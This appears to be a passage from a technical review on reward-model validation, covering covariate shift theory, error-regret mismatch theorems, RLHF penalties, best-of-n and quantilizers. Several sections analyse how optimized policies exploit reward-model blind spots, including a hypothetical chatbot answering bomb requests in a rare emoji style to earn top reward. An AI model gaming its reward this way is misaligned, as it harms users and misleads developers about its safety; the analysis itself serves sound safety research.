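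The second construction also shows that reweighting can do serious harm. Mansour and colleagues had proposed weighting the labelled source inputs to minimize the HΔH-divergence between the reweighted sample and the target sample. In this example, their method puts nearly all the weight on the odd points at the top, which are labelled 1, so the classifier labels the whole top region 1. Ordinary training on S puts the threshold at 0.97, where the source error is lowest, and labels the same region 0. Reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to nearly 0 if the even points are labelled 1, but raises it from nearly 0 to 100% if they are labelled 0. The data are the same in both tasks, so a developer could not use them to decide whether to reweight.

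The exact reweighting formula doesn't apply to inputs outside the support of S, so this doesn't contradict it. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the formula would apply if each missing point had a very small source probability, but the outcome would be the same. The density ratios would be finite but so large that no realistic sample would contain the inputs that matter.

The interleaved points are contrived, and the paper acknowledges that domain adaptation works in practice, for people and animals as well as machines. But the construction is realistic in one respect, which is that when possible inputs far outnumber sampled ones, the same input rarely appears in both the source and target samples. Any combination of labels is then consistent with covariate shift. For example, two samples of 400-word answers probably won't have any answers in common. Even if correctness depends only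 on the full text, we can't infer whether a new text is correct unless we also assume something about how the correctness of similar texts is related.

### Why coverage may not be enough for learning

Learning can be difficult even if S covers every input that T produces. In Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the required sample sizes grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, under assumptions that seem very favourable. No input is more than twice as probable under T as under S, and one of two constant rules, "always 1" or "always 0", is perfect on T. A single labelled target input would show which. With s labelled source inputs and t unlabelled target inputs, Redko and colleagues state the result as follows: no algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most ε with failure probability at most δ if

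s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

Here |X| is the number of possible inputs, and ε + δ is below one half.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Let S be uniform over all inputs, with a random half of them labelled 1 and the rest labelled 0, and let T be uniform over one of those halves. An unlabelled target input helps show which half T covers only if the same input also appears in the labelled source sample. As in the birthday problem, such matches become likely once the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of the number of possible inputs. With ε and δ both at 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, the theorem requires about 775,000 samples. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible 100-word answers, for which the theorem would require almost 10¹⁵⁰ samples.

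These figures apply to learning a new evaluator, not to one that has already passed a test on S. Here, the density-ratio bound limits target error to 4% when source error is 2%, no matter how many inputs are possible. In the simple case, both constant rules are wrong on half of S, so neither would pass. Ben-David (2012) makes a similar distinction in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. Source data are enough if the developer knows a suitable class of models that fits S, but not if they know only that some class fits T. He adds that when developers can't compute the density ratio, learning it from data may take unrealistically large samples from T.

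Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which nearly matching sample sizes are sufficient, and most of the inputs can be unlabelled ones from T. A learner can use these to work out which source labels matter. In an example from the survey by Redko and colleagues, S is divided equally among two opposite points on a sphere, both labelled 1, and the centre, labelled 0. No linear classifier gets all three right, because the centre lies between the other two. But T contains only the centre and one of the outer points. Once the learner sees from unlabelled inputs which outer point T contains, it can use the labels from S to choose a linear classifier that gets both target inputs right.

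### The no-free-lunch proposition

Another possible remedy is to learn a better representation, a summary of the input that keeps what matters for the label and discards the rest. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) study a learner with unlimited labelled data from S. They compare the representation it chooses with a constant one, which discards the input and so gives the same prediction every time. Their no-free-lunch proposition is that for every target distribution outside the support of S on which the learned representation does better than the constant one, there are many others on which it does worse.

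The proof constructs one of the bad distributions. If the learned classifier ever did better than the constant verdict outside the support of S, it must label some input x there differently. The new target distribution puts 90% of its probability on x and spreads the other 10% in the same way as S. The proof sets the true label of x to the constant verdict, which covariate shift allows because S never produces x. The learned classifier is then wrong at least 90% of the time, and the constant verdict is wrong at most 10% of the time. Any share above one half for x would also work, so there are infinitely many bad distributions.

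There can be many bad distributions without any of them being likely. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the proposition may explain why methods for learning robust representations had not consistently outperformed ordinary training on standard benchmarks. This is plausible, but a worst-case result can't establish why particular methods failed on particular images.

The same paper also proves that, under its assumptions, a representation is optimal exactly when it preserves the information needed to predict the label and has the same support under every distribution. For example, a representation that removes greetings maps an answer with a greeting to the same answer without one, which S may already cover. But somebody has to know that greetings don't affect correctness. In the paper's experiments, this kind of knowledge came from image captions. A sketch and a photograph of a dog tend to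 have similar captions, so a representation trained to match captions loses much of the difference between them. This helps explain the robustness of CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The captions cover sketches as well as photographs, so the method gets information about the target from outside the source data.

### Assuming that the error is smooth

A natural objection to these results is that they allow the true objective to be anything outside the support. People often extrapolate successfully because they know something about the structure of the problem, such as that similar inputs have similar values.

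Let r(x) = |U(x) − V(x)| be the size of the proxy's error, and suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. This is called a Lipschitz condition. If a validated input x₀ has error r(x₀), then any input x at distance D from it satisfies

r(x) ≤ r(x₀) + L · D

The mean error on T exceeds the mean error on S by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn S into T. This bound can be useful even when the supports don't overlap. For example, for the policy that adds a greeting to every answer, the Wasserstein distance is small in any metric that treats a greeting as a minor change.

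L is hard to find. In the earlier answer-length example, the straight line is off by at most 0.07 on answers of up to 200 words, and its error on that range never changes faster than 0.2 points per hundred words. If developers used that rate as L, they would conclude that the error at 1,000 words is at most 0.07 + 0.2 × 8, or about 1.7. The actual error is 8.07, because the error changes by up to 1.8 points per hundred words at longer lengths.

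So source data can show that a proposed L is too small, but not that it is large enough. Developers may be able to bound how fast U changes, since they have the model, but they can't bound how fast V changes outside S without assuming something about V.

For binary labels, the Lipschitz condition requires inputs with different labels to be at least 1/L apart, so the data must form well-separated clusters. Ben-David calls it "unrealistically optimistic" to expect this of natural tasks. For example, when labels mark whether answers are correct, changing one digit or adding "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If distance counts changed words, L must therefore be large enough to allow the label to flip when a single word changes.

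A weaker version allows a fraction φ(L) of the inputs from T to violate the condition. It captures the idea that the boundaries between labels run through regions where inputs are rare. With this assumption, Ben-David presents a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest labelled source input. For m source inputs in the d-dimensional unit cube, its expected target error is at most

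2 · opt + φ(L) + 4L · (√d / C) · m^(−1/(d+1))

where opt is the lowest achievable error on T. C is the smallest ratio of source to target probability over a chosen collection of regions, and must be positive.

This lets S miss individual inputs, but S must still reach the regions where T puts its probability. The guarantee therefore covers gaps between old inputs better than it covers a move to a remote region. The number of labels needed also grows quickly with the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving the last term takes 2,048 times as many labels. The survey by Redko and colleagues includes a version of the hardness theorem for smooth labelling rules, which replaces |X| with (L + 1)^d. With L = 2, d = 100 and the same accuracy as before, this still requires more than 5 × 10²³ samples. Estimating φ also requires target labels, because φ describes how often nearby inputs have different labels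 under T.

### Assuming a functional form

A known functional form can support much longer extrapolations. If the value of an answer is a linear function of its length, then exact values at two lengths determine the value at every length. With enough data, noise makes little difference. Suppose developers collect 10,000 ratings of answers with lengths spread evenly up to 200 words, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The standard error of the fitted line is about 0.01σ at 100 words and still only about 0.16σ at 1,000 words.

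In the answer-length example, developers with enough ratings of short answers could discover that the relationship is curved and switch to a quadratic, which would correctly predict a value of 0 at 1,000 words. But suppose the true value also includes the term 0.01 · ℓ(ℓ − 1)(ℓ − 2). This term changes the value by less than 0.004 on answers of up to 200 words, and by 7.2 at 1,000 words. If the ratings have a noise level of 1 point, developers would need more than a million ratings of short answers to detect the term reliably. If the term were exactly zero up to 200 words and large afterwards, they could not detect it with any number of those ratings.

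Knowing the correct form of the labelling rule may not be enough to determine the target labels. Johansson and colleagues give an example on a square centred at the origin. Source inputs lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target inputs lie in the other two. The label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. Suppose the developer knows that the rule is a threshold on a single coordinate. "The vertical coordinate is positive" and "the horizontal coordinate is negative" both fit the source data perfectly, because the two properties always occur together there. The second rule is wrong on every target input, where exactly one of the properties holds.

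The same could happen with a reward model. Suppose all the correct answers in past data were plainly written and all the wrong ones were polished. A model that rewards plain writing would pass every test on S, but it would fail completely on polished correct answers and plain wrong ones. Developers can at least detect this danger in advance by checking which features vary independently in S. If two features always change together, no linear fit can separate their effects.

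Linearity isn't essential for exact extrapolation. Suppose the value of an answer is the sum of one effect for its length and another for its subject, V(a, b) = p(a) + q(b), where p and q can be any functions. Then, for two lengths a and a′ and two subjects b and b′,

V(a′, b′) = V(a′, b) + V(a, b′) − V(a, b)

Suppose short chemistry answers are worth 3 points, long chemistry answers 5 and short law answers 4. If length and subject each add a fixed amount, long law answers must be worth 6, even if S contains none. This inference works only for new combinations of familiar lengths and subjects. It also fails if length and subject interact, for instance if long law answers tend to contain invented cases while long chemistry answers have no similar problem. Developers can test for interactions among the combinations that S contains, but they have to assume that the missing combination follows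 the same pattern.

A guarantee by Cortes and Mohri, which Redko and colleagues include in their survey, covers a broader class of nonlinear models. It applies to kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible function while penalizing its complexity. Suppose the true function can be approximated arbitrarily well within the model class on both the source and target samples, and the kernel is a normalized Gaussian. Then, at every input, the squared loss of the model trained on the source sample differs from that of the model the same method would have trained on a labelled target sample by at most

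2 · √( M · disc / β )

where M is an upper limit on the loss, disc is the discrepancy distance between the two samples, and β is the strength of the complexity penalty.

The bound contains no density ratio, so it can hold even when the supports don't overlap. But keeping the difference below 0.1 requires a very small discrepancy, at most 0.00025 when M = 1 and β = 0.1. The difference is also measured against a model trained on target labels, which may itself be inaccurate. The assumption about the true function includes its values on the target sample, so the developer can't verify the assumption from S.

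### Averaging over possible objectives

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) object in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that worst-case analysis gives too much importance to difficult but rare tasks. They replace the worst case with a probability distribution over tasks, each consisting of a source distribution, a target distribution and a labelling rule. The labelled data rule out some tasks and change the probabilities of the others. The optimal learner then gives each target input the most probable label, and the learner's expected error is the average probability that this label is wrong.

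In the opening example, suppose developers believe that V has a 90% chance of agreeing with U on each input outside the support. Since 30% of T lies there, the expected target error is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. If they believe the chance is 50%, the expected error is 15%. A distribution over tasks therefore gives a single expected error, while the worst-case argument only limits the error to between 0 and 30%.

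Dong and colleagues also measure the remaining uncertainty by the average entropy of the target labels, given everything the learner has observed. Entropy is 0 for a label known for certain and 1 bit for a binary label that is equally likely to take either value. They prove that any learner's expected error on binary labels is at least H²/4 + e², where H is the average entropy and e is the optimal learner's error. With the 90% belief, H is about 0.14 bits and the lower bound is 0.6%, well below the actual minimum of 3%. However, more source data doesn't eliminate the bound. Even unlimited samples determine V only on the support of S, and the remaining uncertainty depends on the initial distribution over tasks.

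Past data could in principle support the 90% figure. If developers had used many similar proxies on new inputs and later collected the true labels, they could count how often the proxies were right. But this evidence would come from other target distributions, and the inputs would have to come from similar searches, because inputs that changed for unrelated reasons would probably include fewer of a proxy's mistakes.

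### Testing an assumption before relying on it

Developers can simulate a shift within S by fitting a model on one part of the data and testing it on another. In the answer-length example, a straight line fitted only to answers of up to 100 words is off by at most 0.02 on that range, but by 0.22 at 200 words. That increase would give developers a clear reason not to use the line at 1,000 words. A random split would not reveal this, because both halves would contain the same range of lengths.

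A successful rehearsal is weaker evidence than a failed one. If the true value rose in a straight line up to 200 words and then fell, the model would pass every rehearsal within S. To rely on the result at 1,000 words, developers would have to assume that nothing important changes between 200 and 1,000.

Sometimes there are good reasons for such an assumption. An engineer who uses a spring to measure weight knows from physics that its extension is proportional to the load, and knows roughly at what load this stops being true. That knowledge comes from experiments on other springs and from a theory of the material, so it can justify a reading outside the range in which the engineer calibrated this spring. Developers know the complete rule for correct arithmetic and can apply it to any answer, however unusual. They have no comparable theory of what makes a long essay or a piece of advice good,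 so they need new labels to support a reward model's scores on unfamiliar essays or advice.

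## Does low test error guarantee a good outcome once a policy is optimized against the proxy?

Even if the past data cover every possible input, a proxy with low test error can lead a search to a bad policy. The search determines which inputs occur by following the proxy's scores, including the wrong ones.

### A shift that follows the proxy's errors

Suppose a policy can give 1,000 different answers to a question, all equally common in the past data. The evaluator correctly scores 990 of them at 0.5. Another five are worth 1 but score 0, and the last five are worth 0 but score 1. The average size of the error is only 0.01, and the average score is exactly right because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. An answer chosen at random would have a 0.5% chance of being overrated, but a search for the highest score would always return an overrated answer, because only those five score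 1.

A second evaluator, trained on fresh data, might overrate five different answers, and the search would then return one of those. So T depends on the errors of the particular proxy that guides the search. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. In its example, an engineer trains a model on measurements of some proteins, such as how brightly they fluoresce, and then uses the model to design a better one. Each protein's properties are fixed, so the labelling rule stays the same. But the training data influence which new proteins the engineer makes, whereas in ordinary covariate shift the new inputs are independent of the training data. The model's error on the designed proteins therefore has an unknown relationship to its error on the training data. In a design search described in *Beyond the training set*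 (2023), the guiding model's error increased dramatically as the search proceeded.

To see how these errors affect the result, let J_V(π) be the average true value that a policy π achieves and J_U(π) its average proxy score. Let π\* be the policy with the highest true value and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy score. Then

J_V(π\*) − J_V(π̂) = [J_V(π\*) − J_U(π\*)] + [J_U(π\*) − J_U(π̂)] + [J_U(π̂) − J_V(π̂)]

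The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy scores higher than π̂. The loss from following the proxy is therefore at most the amount by which U underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates π̂. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) uses a similar decomposition for policies learned from a fixed dataset. It calls the overrating term "spurious correlation" because the choice of π̂ depends on the same errors.

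Overrating is much harder to control than underrating. The best policy doesn't depend on the proxy, so a good estimate for that one policy is enough to limit the first bracket. But π̂ could be any policy, and *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) points out that it may look best only because its estimate has a large error. To limit the last bracket in advance, developers need to limit the proxy's errors on every policy the search might choose.

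A search may also need to leave familiar inputs to find the best ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that past data may contain few examples from the region where the true objective is highest. But leaving familiar inputs means relying on the proxy where it has been tested least.

*Fidelity Regret* (2026) separates the effect of the proxy's guidance from the effect of searching longer. Fixed language models proposed designs, and a proxy score stood in for a more faithful reference. When the search method reported the proxy score back to the model, the average shortfall on the reference rose from 0.602 after one round of refinement to 0.742 after five. It did not rise with more search when the model never received the score. With a reference for which the proxy was misleading, more search increased the shortfall from 0.558 to 0.674. With one for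 which optimizing the proxy exactly would produce no shortfall, the same kind of search reduced it from 0.313 to 0.199. Some of the estimates are imprecise, and the intervals around 0.602 and 0.742 overlap. But the opposite trends are good evidence that the harm came from errors in the proxy rather than from search itself.

### What makes a data distribution safe

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low test error rules out this kind of failure. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error on the data distribution but produces a policy with high regret.

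Their main setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the policy observes a state, chooses an action, and receives a reward that depends on both. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the state is the question, the action is the answer, and the state-action pair is what the earlier sections called the input. In longer tasks, a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and J_V(π) is the expected discounted total. The regret of a policy is

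Reg(π) = (max J_V − J_V(π)) / (max J_V − min J_V)

so the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1.

In Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a data distribution S is safe for an error level ε and a regret limit L if every policy π̂ that meets the following two conditions for some reward model U has regret below L:

1. U has an average error of at most ε on S, where the error on a pair is |U − V| divided by the range of V (its highest value minus its lowest).
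2. π̂ maximizes J_U, or J_U minus a penalty if the developers use one.

The first condition refers to the exact average error, so sampling noise in the test doesn't affect it. The definition also covers every reward model that meets this condition, so S is unsafe if even one of them leads to a policy with regret of L or more.

### How small the error has to be

The paper's first result, Theorem 3.1, is positive. If S gives every state-action pair positive probability, then S is safe for some ε above zero, whatever the regret limit. This is because a small average error limits the error on every pair. Suppose V ranges from 0 to 1. If a pair has probability p, an error of size r on that pair adds p · r to the average, so r can be at most ε/p. As ε shrinks, U must get closer to V on every pair, until any policy that is best for U is good enough for V.

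Proposition 3.2 gives a value of ε that is small enough. S is safe if

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range J_V / range V) · min S(s, a) · L

where min S(s, a) is the probability of the rarest pair.

For a single question, decomposing the loss gives almost the same bound. When the chosen answer differs from the best one, the loss is at most the sum of the errors on those two answers. Each error has a weight of at least p_min, the probability of the rarest answer, in the average error ε, so their sum is at most ε/p_min. Regret is therefore below L whenever ε is below p_min · L. This bound can't be improved, because the rarest answer might be worth exactly L less than the best one. An evaluator could then overrate it by L, which would tie it for first place and add only p_min · L to the average error. The published formula is stricter by a factor of √2 and, according to Fluri's summary, is tight up to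 that factor.

The product (1 − γ) · range J_V / range V is at most 1, because discounted rewards can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one. Suppose this product equals 1, the rarest pair has probability one in a million, and the developers will accept regret up to 0.1. The average error must then be below 0.1 × 10⁻⁶/√2, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

Developers would have difficulty confirming an error this low even if they had achieved it. To conclude with 95% confidence that the average error is below 7 in 100 million, they would need about 42 million test cases with no errors. The requirement is far stricter for language models. In the earlier example with 10³⁰⁰ possible answers, the rarest answer has a probability of at most 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the error must be below 10⁻³⁰¹.

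The bound depends on the rarest pair because an unrestricted search can put all of T's probability on a single input. The largest possible density ratio is then 1/p_min, so the density-ratio bound also depends on the rarest pair.

### Why no fixed error level is enough

Developers usually set an acceptable test error without knowing how rare the rarest input is. This can go wrong because, by Proposition 3.3, the data distribution S is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it ever produces have a total probability below ε under S.

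The proof constructs a reward model that agrees with V except on the pairs produced by the bad policy, where it gives very high rewards. Without a penalty, these rewards need only equal the maximum of V. The error on each of these pairs is then at most the full range of V, and the pairs make up less than a share ε of the data, so the average error is below ε. But the bad policy receives the top reward at every step, so no policy scores higher.

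Fluri's summary illustrates this with a chatbot that developers train to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. The chatbot could write a harmful answer in many styles, and at least one of them is likely to be very rare in the training data. The summary's example is a style that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Suppose one training answer in 10,000 uses this style, and the reward model gives every such answer the highest score. This adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the model's average error. But a policy that answers every dangerous request in this style would get the highest possible score and would be harmful every time.

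The developers could add cat-emoji answers to the training data, but Corollary 3.4 shows that this has a limit. If at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L, and no two of them ever produce the same state-action pair, then every data distribution is unsafe. At an error level of 1%, 100 such policies are enough. Each policy produces its own set of pairs, and the sets don't overlap, so the probabilities that the data distribution S gives them add up to at most 1. At least one set therefore has a probability of 1% or less, and a reward model can be completely wrong about that set without exceeding the permitted error. If developers collect more data on one style of answer, the other styles make up a smaller share.

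A language model can easily have a hundred bad policies. Seven yes-or-no choices about style, such as whether to write in verse or whether to use emoji for spaces, give 128 combinations. A harmful answer is harmful in every combination, and two policies that each always use a different combination never produce the same answer. More data on rare styles could help in practice if it let the developers reduce the average error. The corollary only rules out solving the problem by changing the proportions of styles in the data while the permitted average error stays at 1%.

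For searches without a penalty, Theorem 3.5 gives a list of linear inequalities for any task and regret limit, and S is safe if and only if it satisfies all of them. The simplest case has one question, with a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0. Let p be the probability of the bad answer under S. A reward model can score the bad answer at least as high as the good one by raising the bad answer's score to 1, which gives an average error of p, or by lowering the good answer's score to 0, which gives an average error of 1 − p. Any mixture of the two changes gives an average error at least as large as the smaller of p and 1 − p, so S is safe exactly when both are greater than ε.

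At an error level of 1%, the past data must therefore contain more than 1% bad answers. If developers collect data from a reference policy that gives the bad answer only 0.5% of the time, the data are unsafe, even though the policy is very good. Improving the reference policy can therefore make its data less suitable for validating a reward model. In larger tasks, developers can't check the inequalities, because the coefficients depend on the true objective and on which policies have high regret.

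### Staying close to the reference policy

The usual penalty for straying from the reference policy might keep the search out of rarely tested regions, and Theorem 4.1 provides some support for this. Suppose S covers every pair, the penalty is lowest at the reference policy, and the reference policy is not already the best compromise between true value and penalty. Then, if the error is small enough, optimizing the reward model with the penalty produces a policy with lower regret than the reference policy.

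To see why, suppose first that the reward model is perfect. The optimized policy then achieves a better trade-off between true value and penalty than the reference policy. Since its penalty is no lower, its true value must be higher. This advantage remains if the reward model is close enough to V on every pair. But the guarantee is only that the optimized policy improves on the reference policy. If the reference policy has a regret of 0.6, a policy with a regret of 0.59 meets the guarantee. The reward model's error may also have to be extremely small for the guarantee to hold, as is the case without a penalty.

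Theorem 4.2 is the corresponding negative result. S is unsafe if the pairs produced by a deterministic policy with the worst possible true value have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C) under S, where C is a constant that depends on the task, the regret limit and the penalty. The construction is the same as before, except that the rewards on these pairs must be high enough to outweigh the penalty. This makes the errors larger, so the pairs must be rarer to keep the average error within ε.

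A KL penalty of strength β makes an answer's density ratio proportional to exp(U/β). Suppose β is 0.1, a harmful answer is worth 0 and has a reference probability of one in a million, and all other answers are worth 1 and get a score of 1. For the optimized policy to give the harmful answer half the time, the reward model has to score it at 1 + 0.1 · ln(10⁶), or about 2.4. This adds only about 2.4 in a million to the average error. If the answer were a million times rarer, the required score would be about 3.8, but the added error would be less than 4 in a trillion. As an answer becomes rarer, the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while the weight of that error in the test falls in proportion to the answer's probability.

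In this example, the harmful answer's score is well above the true objective's maximum. If the reward model's scores were capped at 1, the harmful answer would stay as rare as under the reference policy. Such limits depend on the search method and the strength of the penalty, and the theorem doesn't assume that scores are capped.

Theorem 6.1 applies the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the usual KL penalty. Suppose every question has an answer bad enough to exceed the regret limit, and the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give that answer. Then the data that the reference policy generates are unsafe whatever mix of questions the developers use, because the answers still come from the same policy. Fluri argues in a summary that language models probably meet this condition, since they concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of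 the possible answers.

### The worst-case objection

The main objection is that the theorems don't account for which reward models training finds. A distribution is unsafe if a single bad reward model meets the error limit, even if no realistic training procedure would produce that model. Fluri raises this objection himself in his summary, where he notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and leaves open how far the theorems explain failures observed in practice. He describes the results as "weak evidence" that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

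As the summary suggests, the RLHF theorem only partly answers this objection. It takes into account the form of the training by including preference data, the loss used for them and the KL penalty. But it applies to every reward model with a low loss and doesn't consider which of them a neural network is likely to learn.

The theorems also assume that the search reaches the policy that is best for U. In practice, developers stop training after a limited time, and a rare answer may have little influence before then. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for policy gradient, the usual method of training a language model on rewards. Suppose the proxy is wrong only about a set of answers, and compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true objective. After a training time of up to t, the total variation distance between the two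 policies is at most δ if the initial probability of the misjudged answers is at most

2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²t))

Here Δ is the size of the largest error and B is the largest norm of the vectors that represent the answers. An answer affects each update in proportion to its current probability. For instance, if an answer has a one-in-a-million chance and scores one point above average, it directly contributes only about a millionth of a point to the update.

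This guarantee weakens quickly with training time. If Δ and B are both 1 and the two policies may differ by 0.05, the guarantee requires the misjudged answers to have an initial probability of at most about 4.5 in a million at t = 1, and at most about 2 in 10 billion at t = 2. The proof also assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single question. The result doesn't conflict with those of Fluri and colleagues. Shang and colleagues describe the policy after limited optimization, while Fluri and colleagues describe it at the end of unlimited optimization, by which point a rare error that was harmless early in training can be decisive.

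Shang and colleagues also show that a high test error doesn't imply a bad outcome. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, a policy trained on the true objective first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can remain there for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 could have a considerably higher average test error, because that answer is relatively common, but it leads the policy to the best answer sooner.

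### Failures with ordinary training methods

The theorems construct reward models that are wrong where optimization leads, but ordinary methods can produce similar errors without an adversary. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with a single quantity t between 0 and 1, such as the size of a dose. The past data cover this range evenly. The true value rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noise-free data and uses least squares to fit a straight line through the origin.

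Suppose the peak value is 1 and t₀ is 0.99. The fitted line is 0.995t, which is very close to the truth except in the last hundredth of the range. Its average absolute error is about 1.2%. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer chooses t = 1, where the predicted value is 0.995 and the true value is 0. In the terms of Fluri and colleagues, the regret is 1.

The example depends on a very steep drop and a model that can't represent it. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a drop might be unlikely in practice, but argue that errors like this have more places to occur in problems with many variables. They also construct a case where the model class contains the true rule. Suppose past decisions assigned nearly everyone to location B, and a person's outcome is b · x in any location, where x is a personal characteristic. With so little data from location A, it is hard to tell whether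 x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, divides the effect equally between the two explanations. Its predictions are accurate for B but half as large as they should be for A. It therefore predicts that people with negative x would do better in A, and overstates the average outcome of the new assignments by about 0.2b. A second model trained on separate data makes the same mistake, so splitting the data doesn't reveal it.

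In this second case, the chosen policy does no harm, because location makes no difference to anyone, but the promised gain isn't real. Bastani and colleagues find the same effect in a simulation of refugee resettlement with 43 locations, where they generated outcomes so that no assignment could improve expected employment. Evaluation with the predictive models still produced estimated gains of about 60%, within the 22–75% range that earlier papers reported for similar methods on real data. The simulation doesn't show that the gains in those papers were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the earlier teams produced estimates that did not rely on a predictive model, and these supported real gains.

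The mistake is common in published work. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated a model and then used it to optimize decisions. In 53, the reported benefit came from a predictive model, and 25 of those cited the model's accuracy as a reason to trust the result.

### What the theorems still establish

If we accept the worst-case objection, the theorems don't establish how likely any particular training run is to fail. A distribution can be unsafe by their definition and still produce good policies almost every time. But the theorems do show that we can't conclude from low average error on S that the optimized policy will be good without a further assumption, either about which reward models training produces or about how far the search goes.

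Passing the test is not evidence for the assumption about reward models, because the harmful models in the proofs pass it too. A stricter test helps only if the permitted error is small compared with the probability of the rarest inputs the search can reach. Corollary 3.4 shows that better-chosen data can't replace the assumption either when there are enough separate ways to fail. Evidence for the assumption could come from new labels on the answers optimized policies produce, or from knowledge of how a training method behaves on rare inputs.

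Developers can also change what the search maximizes. An approach called pessimism replaces U with a lower limit on the true value, so the search can no longer choose a policy because of an overestimate. In the decomposition of the loss, the last bracket is then never positive, so the loss is at most the amount by which the lower limit falls below the best policy's true value. For a rare style with no reliable labels, the lower limit might be the worst possible value. The search would then avoid the cat-emoji answers, but it would also avoid rare answers that are excellent.

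Less drastic lower limits require assumptions about the true objective. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) scores each policy by the lowest reward it would receive under any setting of the reward model's parameters that is plausible given the data. This score is a valid lower limit only if one of those settings describes the true objective, and a test on S can't confirm this for answers that S almost never contains.

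## How far can each kind of search go before the validation stops applying?

The theorems of Fluri and colleagues describe searches that can put all their probability on a single rare answer. Many practical searches can't do this, because the procedure limits the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an answer is under the search than under the validation distribution. If the limit is 10, for example, a validated error rate of 2% can't rise above 20%.

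### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n can select an answer only if it is among the n draws. The chance that a given answer x appears is at most n · P_S(x), so best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as probable, whatever the proxy. If ties are negligible, the exact density ratio is n · F(x)^(n−1), where F(x) is the share of answers under S that score lower than x. Only the highest-scoring answers have a ratio close to n. With 16 draws, the ratio for an answer with the median score is about 0.0005.

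The earlier blind-spot calculation works for any number of draws. If the evaluator is wrong on a share ε of the answers to every question and ranks all of these answers at the top, then

err_T = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 2%, this is 18% for 10 draws, 28% for 16 and 87% for 100. The density-ratio bound is slightly higher, at 20% for 10 draws and 32% for 16, and it reaches 100% at 50 draws, where it is no longer informative.

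The same errors do less damage when they are concentrated on a few questions. If they are all on a fifth of the questions, and affect 10% of the answers to each, best-of-16 returns a wrong answer to 81% of those questions but only 16% of questions overall. Choosing among answers doesn't change which questions people ask, so the overall error rate can't rise above one fifth.

Developers can also use the formula to limit n. To keep the target error below 10%, they can use at most 5 draws if the source error is 2%, or 105 if it is 0.1%. Uncertainty in the held-out test also affects this limit. If the true error is 3.4%, the upper end of that test's margin, the worst case for best-of-16 is about 42% instead of 28%. If the evaluator made no mistakes on 10,000 cases, developers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.03%, which would allow about 350 draws under the same 10% limit.

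Knowing the search procedure is more useful here than knowing its KL divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier result that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most ln n − 1 + 1/n, or about 1.8 nats for 16 draws. Developers who knew only this figure would have to allow for a target error of 64%, even with the exact version of the KL bound.

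### Quantilizers and softer selection

A quantilizer sets the largest density ratio directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of such a system trying to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction q of actions, ranked by the proxy, and keeps their relative probabilities the same as under S. The density ratio is 1/q for actions in the top fraction and zero for the rest.

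The same limit applies to any kind of harm, including harms the developers never measured. If ordinary trading strategies cause a crash once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes a crash at most once in 10,000 times.

A quantilizer with q = 10% has the same largest density ratio as best-of-10. Its worst-case error is slightly higher, at 20%, but its choices average the 95th percentile of S, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. No search with the same limit on the density ratio can average a higher score, because the quantilizer already gives the highest-scoring answers as much probability as the limit allows. Developers can approximate it by drawing 100 answers and choosing at random among the ten best, which also keeps every density ratio at or below 10.

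Aminian and colleagues study a similar method called soft best-of-n. It draws n answers and then picks one with probability proportional to exp(b · U), where b controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, every answer's density ratio is at most

n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−b))

With b = 2 and 100 draws, this is about 6.9, and more draws can't raise it above e², or about 7.4. In their experiment with a weak reward model, harmlessness fell when ordinary best-of-n used many draws, and softer selection reduced the fall. The effect was small, with scores staying between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalized scale.

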